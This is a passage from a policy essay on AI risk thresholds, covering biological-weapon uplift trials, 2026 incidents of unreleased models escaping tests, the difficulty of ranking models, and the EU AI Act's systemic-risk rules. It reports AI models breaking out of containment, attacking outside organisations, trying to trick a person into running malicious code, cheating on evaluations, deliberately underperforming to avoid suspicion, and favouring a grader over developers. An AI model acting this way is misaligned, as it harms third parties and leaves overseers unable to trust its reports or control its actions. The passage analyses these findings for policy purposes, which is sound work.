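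A fixed capability line would not have solved the problem by itself either. It could have stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, and resellers can get around restrictions on closed models. The line would have had to apply before release, when it was hardest to know how useful the model would be to attackers.

A regulator deciding whether to relax a rule on weaker models could count the known serious flaws that still have no patch and the computers that still run unpatched software. Both counts would be incomplete, but they would measure the danger more directly than a ranking of models does. They would also reflect delays that no benchmark measures. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that, on the day of the PHP release, some operators were still trying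 to find out whether they ran PHP.

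## Biological weapons: a danger that does not depend on rank

Biological weapons make the strongest case for absolute thresholds because deaths from an engineered disease can't be undone, whereas the owner of a hacked server can usually repair the damage. If a model can help a person with basic training cause mass death, it can still do so after ten better models exist, because those models don't make people immune to the disease.

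If the better models are well guarded and the older model has no safeguards, someone planning an attack would choose the older model, which a rule for leading systems doesn't cover.

Barak's argument that larger attacks are much harder is also weaker for biological weapons. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) points out that a biological agent copies itself and spreads from person to person, so a small release can become a large one without further work by the attacker.

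### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't un-invent a technology once it has been invented.

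Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They need rare materials and large facilities, so only states have built them. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one from ordinary materials. Almost everybody would be horrified by the idea of using it, but cities would still be destroyed, because a few people among billions would want to destroy them.

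Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The changes concern three current conditions: states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

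Bostrom describes several kinds of dangerous technology, including weapons that give states an incentive to strike first. The most relevant kind here lets a few people cause vast harm cheaply. One of his examples is biological tools that anyone with basic training could use to kill millions.

The risk of a biological attack depends heavily on how many people are capable of one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one person in ten million would carry out such an attack if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them is willing. If 100 million people have it, about ten of them are willing, and only one needs to succeed, as with weak agents trying to steal a leading model. An AI model that teaches the skill raises the number of capable people without making anyone less willing to attack. The calculation assumes that skill and willingness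 are unrelated. They may not be, since people who want to kill strangers could be worse than average at long, careful projects.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is certainly true, and some of the remedies he discusses, such as very intensive surveillance, could be dangerous themselves. The argument also doesn't establish whether today's AI models are a technology of this kind, which depends on how much they help people make biological weapons.

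### What the trials found

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

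Four people who used models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people who did not use them (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing, but none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant in the main analysis. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have more than doubled people's chances, or reduced them by about a quarter.

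The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The task was also easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and carry out the whole project.

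One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that explanation. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies the models' frequent bad advice as another cause, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations.

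For one task, the original analysis counted 56 of the participants with AI models as having chosen suitable materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. The participants with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, models from 2026 no longer make several of these planning mistakes, and a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

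A second trial, done entirely on computers, found a much larger effect with models from the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

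The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Much of the result also depends on a very small group, since ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests the novices didn't know how to use them well.

The two trials are compatible, because answering a question about laboratory work is much easier than doing the work. A regulator is still left with an awkward range, from no clear benefit in the laboratory to a fourfold benefit in answering questions. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and what is needed to estimate real risk. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from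 long laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak protection, so it would be unwise to take reassurance from the laboratory trial.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. The model scored only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra and did worse than it on two other biology tests. SecureBio found no step change in biological ability. These scores leave out questions that the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

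The evidence is weaker for entirely new threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. However, only two experts took part, and they deliberately used simple, open-ended prompts, so a specialist who pressed harder might have got more.

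Much less is known about open-weight models. The laboratory trial blocked them, so it provides no direct evidence of how much they help. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal comparison in which one expert graded answers to a single harmless research question. Two open-weight models scored 85 per cent at their highest settings, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent. One harmless question is very weak evidence about dangerous work. But the models in both trials date from mid-2025, and open-weight models trail the leaders by only months, so today's open-weight models are probably at least as capable in general as the models the novices used.

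### Where the companies put the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both set absolute thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which the table summarises.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated |
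| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Developing a new weapon, with effects at least comparable to Covid-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a new or regulated one without human help | None stated |

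At the first threshold, Anthropic keeps filters on its models, restricts exemptions to trusted users and protects the weights from theft. At the second, it applies equally strong or stronger protections to more kinds of use. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

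EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework for these ratings, so the thresholds may change.

The dates in the last column matter because OpenAI's threshold would otherwise rise as dangerous models became common. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used the tools available on the day of the test instead, then once one company had released a dangerous model, a second company could release an equally dangerous one and truthfully report that it added nothing.

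The marginal-risk argument returns, however, in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is partly reasonable, because safeguards on one model do little good when a similarly dangerous model is available without them. But if ten dangerous models lack safeguards, that is a reason to guard or withdraw all ten, and if every developer relaxes its safeguards because of the others, none has a reason to be the first to strengthen them.

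An absolute threshold can still be too high or too low. The trials show how hard it is to tell whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and a company that waited for a conclusive laboratory result might not get one until long after release. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. Acting on such limited evidence is reasonable when failing to restrict a dangerous model could kill a great many people, but some models will face restrictions they don't need.

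### Whether better defences could raise the line

Supporters of rank-relative rules can reasonably reply that the danger of a biological weapon depends partly on how well society can prevent, detect and treat the disease. If stronger aligned systems improved those defences enough, a model that could help cause mass death today might later be able to help cause only a small outbreak.

The reply is right in principle, but most of these defences take a long time to build.

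| Defence | How it helps | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check customers and refuse dangerous orders | The US government issued guidance in 2010; Anthropic was still calling for a legal requirement in June 2026 |
| Detection | Monitoring finds a new disease before it has spread widely | Years to build a network |
| Vaccines | Fewer people fall ill or die | About 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine with large-trial results, after many years of earlier research |
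| Protective equipment | Reusable respirators keep essential workers safe from many diseases | Years to build stockpiles, but they are ready at once when an outbreak starts |

Anthropic's framework warns that surveillance systems, stockpiles and response capacity take years to build and can't be put together in a crisis, though it doesn't give a timetable for each defence.

A government could probably improve screening faster than any other defence, since suppliers already have software for it. The delay has been mostly political. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described gaps in screening and in American rules for risky research as recently as September. A better model might spot more suspicious orders, but a careless supplier could still ignore them.

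Vaccines show most clearly what AI can and can't speed up. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Testing the vaccine in people, getting approval and making it took nearly all the remaining time. If AI had reduced the design time to zero, the vaccine would have arrived about two days earlier. AI could save more time with a disease that scientists understand less well, or by helping them develop medicines that work against whole families of viruses before anyone needs them. Anthropic recommends paying for such work, but there is little evidence so far that AI has shortened the whole path from a new disease to a vaccinated population.

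If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. The vaccine coalition CEPI aims to have a new vaccine ready for use in those same 100 days, three times as fast as in 2020. Even a vaccine that met this target would arrive in the middle of a very large outbreak. Detecting the disease 20 days earlier would leave a sixteenth as many cases when the response began. Respirators and cleaner indoor air reduce spread even before anyone knows what the disease is, so attackers can't easily get around them by choosing an unfamiliar one.

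In the long run, these defences could justify a higher threshold, which would allow more capable models. In the earlier example, 100 million capable people included about ten willing attackers. If screening and police work stopped 90 per cent of them, about one would remain. If detection and protective equipment also cut the deaths per attack by 90 per cent, expected deaths would fall to a hundredth of the original number.

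As with replication, though, the threshold should depend on how strong the defences are, not on how models rank. It may also have to fall, since stockpiles expire and governments tend to forget the lessons of one epidemic before the next.

For the next few years, the line should be close to absolute. Before raising it, a regulator could check how many DNA suppliers screen their orders, how long it takes to detect a simulated outbreak in a surprise drill, and how many essential workers have a respirator that fits. The checks should be strictest before open-weight models are released, because their developers can't restore the filters if the defences prove worse than expected.

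## Unreleased models and the difficulty of knowing who leads

Checks before release come too late if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened several times in 2026. These incidents are evidence about which systems need the closest watching and how hard it is for outsiders to tell which systems are the most capable.

### The incidents and the pauses

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). In early August, Meta reported that a model it was still developing had hacked an outside system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

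The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in three weeks, all in tests with safeguards deliberately lowered. Britain's AISI also saw agents from OpenAI and Anthropic take unauthorised actions in its own tests. In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

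On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new rules, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the work.

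A second pause soon followed. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) links the pause to that incident. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. During the pause it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

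OpenAI published a fuller set of safeguards on 18 November, covering research, internal use and release. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, asked both companies for more information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

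In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but that the Act exempts research and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the Act would not cover the stage of development at which the incidents happened.

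### Whether the strongest models were the problem

The incidents seem to support the view that regulators should concentrate on the leading systems. They involved some of the most advanced developers, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the OpenAI model involved as unreleased. If the strongest existing model escapes, there is no stronger one to stop it.

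Persistence is a plausible reason why better models would cause more incidents of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for a long time. Its persistence helped it solve them, but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. Even limited use inside the company revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests.

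But the incidents can't show that leading models are more likely to escape than weaker ones, because the leading companies probably run far more tests of this kind. Suppose a leading company runs 1,000 risky tests and has three escapes, while a smaller company runs 50 and has none. If the smaller company's models escaped at the same rate, it would still have an 86 per cent chance of having no escapes. Smaller companies may also be worse at noticing escapes or less willing to disclose them. A fair comparison would need the number of tests, which the companies haven't published.

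The Next Web points out that open models have also broken out of test environments. So although the incidents are a good reason to contain leading systems carefully during development, they don't justify exempting other systems.

### Leaders that outsiders haven't seen

The incidents also show that a rule triggered by release can miss the most important period. Some of the models were still in development, so a regulator who ranked only public models would not have included them.

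A ranking of public models in October would have left out Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) recorded its observations of the model on 23 September and judged it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1, then available to the public, on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days later. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by about 35 per cent in 47 days.

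Hidden models can easily reverse the order of two companies that are close together, as in this invented example.

| | Score of best released model | Score of best unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 140 |
| Company B | 110 | 115 |

A rule for the top released model would cover Company B's model with a score of 110, which is only the third strongest of the four. It would place no special requirements on Company A's strongest model, even if hundreds of the company's researchers were already using it.

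The gap between a company's public and unreleased models may often be small. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) compared the two groups in a METR chart of Anthropic's progress, in *dprkay's Shortform*. Two unreleased models seemed to be other versions of public ones, and the gaps were equal to about three weeks of progress. This is one reader's inference from a chart that lacks most of its supporting data. But even three weeks could change who is first if the leading companies are only a few weeks apart.

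Supporters of rank-relative rules could reply that a regulator doesn't need a perfect ranking of models. The same few companies would probably be near the top whether or not unreleased models were counted, so the strict rules could apply to everything those companies train. This would solve much of the problem, but it would also subject the leaders' small, harmless models to strict rules and miss another company that made a sudden advance in secret.

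### Why rank is hard to measure

Even a regulator with access to every model would have trouble ranking them, because models are good at different things. In SecureBio's tests, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology but lower on two other biology tests. A regulator worried about biological weapons could therefore name either model as the leader, depending on the test.

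A high rank also doesn't mean that a model is good at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its general index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in the length of tasks that models can complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Most of this gap affects estimates of absolute capability rather than rank. But if an OpenAI model and a Google model had equal benchmark-based estimates, the internal figures would put OpenAI's model about a quarter ahead. That lead may not be real, because the companies may measure their internal work differently.

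Tests by Kinniment and colleagues at METR show why it is getting harder to know who leads. Their November study added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to judge whether a research idea is good, which is slower than having a computer check whether a program runs and leaves more room for disagreement. The study also covers only public models.

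Scores also depend on how much effort testers put in. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers choose the software that gives the model its tools and adjust it on a small set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Afterwards they look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR warns that its list does not include all of the most capable models, and for a time it had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

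Even after the runs are finished, a model's rank can depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake in March lowered its time-horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent for recent models and by less for earlier ones. A new model that had seemed 10 per cent ahead of an older one could therefore have ended up behind it, though neither model had changed.

The size of a lead is even harder to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like temperature, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier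 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that applied to every system with at least half the leader's time horizon would cover a different range of abilities as the leader improved.

Models can also distort the results by cheating. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as failures could underrate a capable model, while counting them as successes would credit it with work it hadn't done.

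Other models may score below their actual ability on tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that AI systems usually know when people are testing them and behave better then, and that capable ones may also hold back their performance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Underperformance would defeat an absolute threshold too, but under a relative rule, a leader that underperforms also sets the threshold for everyone else in the wrong place.

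Developers have their own reasons to mislead people about who leads. Seeming to be ahead helps a company attract investors or customers, but seeming to be second helps it avoid any stricter rules for the leader. A company may also hide how it got ahead, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's October assessment.

A company can test its own model against an absolute threshold, but to work out its rank it needs its rivals' results, including those for models they haven't announced. A regulator could collect these confidentially, but would have to act quickly. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies more than four months after OpenAI's July disclosure. At the recent rate of progress, the length of the tasks leading models could complete would have more than doubled in that time.

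### Whether the leaders are aligned

The containment argument requires the leading systems to be aligned, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't establish that they are. Agents that attack outside organisations during a test are not reliably doing what their developers intend. However, because the tests are run with lowered safeguards, they are a poor guide to how often released models would do the same.

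Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, looked for a less visible problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its developer wants or to do whatever the grader rewards. It behaves the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to separate the two aims.

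1. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as articles and memos.
2. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences.
3. Both copies then faced a task in which they had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish.

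The documents described what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The first copy would break its promise less often than the second if the model cared only about the leadership's wishes, and more often if it cared about the grader.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

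| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the earlier version's rate by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also described a leadership that preferred finishing the task.

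The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training continued. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

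The experiment doesn't show that today's released models behave like the late version of o3. Companies add safety training before release, and o3 is much older than the current leaders. The results also come mainly from coding tasks, where graders are especially prominent in training. But Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning, and suspect that ordinary safety training may not remove it. A model that optimises for a high score can behave well whenever it predicts that a grader will reward good behaviour.

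Such a model could still be useful for defence if people could check its work. It might patch a server properly because it expected someone to test the patch. It would be much less reliable at finding a hidden population of misaligned agents, because a grader can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a careless one.

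## The EU AI Act: a definition that moves with the most advanced models

Under the AI Act, EU officials may have to rank models despite these difficulties. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class mainly because it compares well with the most advanced models, but the Act also uses a fixed amount of training compute to identify likely members.

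### A relative definition with an absolute presumption

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The same article presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

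The two parts have complementary strengths. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that a specific rule, such as a number, gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date. A general principle adapts better but is harder to enforce.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide to add a model to the class if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The criteria also include the model's capabilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the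 EU market if at least 10,000 businesses there are registered users, so a mediocre model could enter the class because it is popular.

### One model through the procedure

Suppose a company plans to train a model, M, with 3 × 10^25 operations. The steps below follow the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, its *General FAQ* and its 2025 guidelines.

1. **Notification.** The company estimates M's compute before the main training run. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that M will pass 10^25.
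2. **Rebuttal.** The company can argue in its notification that M is an exception, for instance by forecasting benchmark scores well below the leaders'. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.
3. **Decision.** If the Commission accepts the argument, M leaves the class when the company hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, M has been in the class since it met the threshold.
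4. **Duties.** The company has to evaluate M, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect M and the computers that hold it.
5. **Designation.** If M had needed only 8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still have designated it under Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.
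6. **Removal.** The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

Under the guidelines, the company can't get M out of the class at the second step by showing that its safeguards make M safe, because the class depends on what a model can do. A leading model is therefore in the class whether or not it is aligned.

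### Whether the compute figure should rise

The Commission has to change the compute figure when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that this means changing it as the frontier advances. They reason that if Article 3(64) referred to the most advanced models on a particular date, the legislators would have named the date for legal certainty. Since the definition therefore covers a changing set of models, the figure used to identify them has to change too.

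The contrary reading is that the compute threshold should keep identifying models with roughly the same dangerous abilities. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, gives this some support. It calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, and for adjusting them to reflect algorithmic improvements. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a threshold tied to that ability would have to fall.

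The two readings diverge quickly. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. If both trends applied to the models in question, the figure would change as follows.

| Purpose of the figure | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
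| Keep pace with the largest training runs | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Give developers a stable number | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Keep finding models of the same ability | 10^25 | about 1.6 × 10^24 |

The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest. M, at 3 × 10^25, would fall below the rising figure in under ten months but stay far above the falling one.

Heim and Koessler's reading fits the definition better. In its guidelines, the Commission, like them, expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

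The threshold hasn't changed so far. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models say they wrote its safety and security chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the code. They warned that a fixed threshold of 10^25 might soon take in many models that were no longer among the most advanced. They suggested that the Commission raise the figure, base thresholds partly on capability, and create a faster way to contest the presumption.

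Heim and Koessler think the threshold should depend on more than the frontier. Regulators might raise it if they learn that some models pose little risk, or if society gets better at coping with attacks. They might lower it if algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler criticise Article 51 for leaving out society's ability to cope and better knowledge of which models are risky. The first omission matters a great deal for the containment argument, because a stronger leading model makes M less dangerous only if people use it to improve their defences. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the technology, but not to check whether defences have improved as well.

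### The same model two years later

Suppose model M matched the most advanced models when its developer notified the Commission, and could help a novice make a biological weapon. Two years later, a dozen models are much better than M, so it no longer matches the most advanced ones, but it is as useful to an attacker as before.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If the level that counts as high-impact has risen above M's capabilities, M's developer could argue that the model's risk is no longer systemic. That result would be sensible if the risk involved a software flaw that everyone has since patched, but perverse if it involved biological weapons, because the risk would stop counting as systemic just as more models came to pose it.

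M probably wouldn't leave the class automatically. Its compute would still exceed the 10^25 threshold unless the Commission had raised that threshold. Article 52 sets out a right to later reassessment only for models the Commission has designated, but M entered the class through the compute presumption. Its developer could still argue that M no longer meets the definition, but the article contains no procedure for handling such a request.

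This could lead to different treatment of equally dangerous models. Suppose another company trains a model, N, two years after M, with the same abilities and the same amount of compute. Because the guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, N's developer could show that N was far behind and keep it out of the class, while M stayed in. Each model's classification would then depend on its rank when it was notified, which doesn't measure how dangerous the model is now.

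Even if M stays in the class, some of its developer's duties may lapse as M falls behind newer models. Most developers' detailed duties come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a company must update a model's safety report at least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable on the market. Once the company sells several better models, M's report no longer needs these regular updates, though a serious incident or a major change to M would still require one.

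The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment, which protects against theft, if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This rule depends on the model's rank, and it makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so even a leading closed model could qualify for the exemption fairly soon.

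Open-weight models lag further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. If a company compared only general capability, it could stop protecting a model two or three months before open-weight models were as good at hacking. The exemption would be safer if the company had to show that an open-weight model was at least as capable in each dangerous field.

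Other parts of the Code use absolute thresholds. For each main type of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, a company has to define measurable levels of capability and explain what safeguards it would need at each. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. M doesn't drop below these levels when other models improve.

But the absolute protections apply to M's developer only while M is in the class, and the class is defined relatively. If M left the class, its developer would no longer have to assess and reduce systemic risks. If M were also free and open-source, its developer might no longer have to keep technical documentation for the authorities.

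The Commission could prevent this by designating M under Annex XIII. That would be easiest if M were still widely used, and harder if M were an open-weight model that a few people had downloaded, because those people might not appear in any count of registered users.

### Comparing a new model with one already assessed

The Code also uses a more careful kind of comparison to reduce some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for reduced duties on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

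A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Second, the company must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. Third, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

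The new model then has to meet three more.

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
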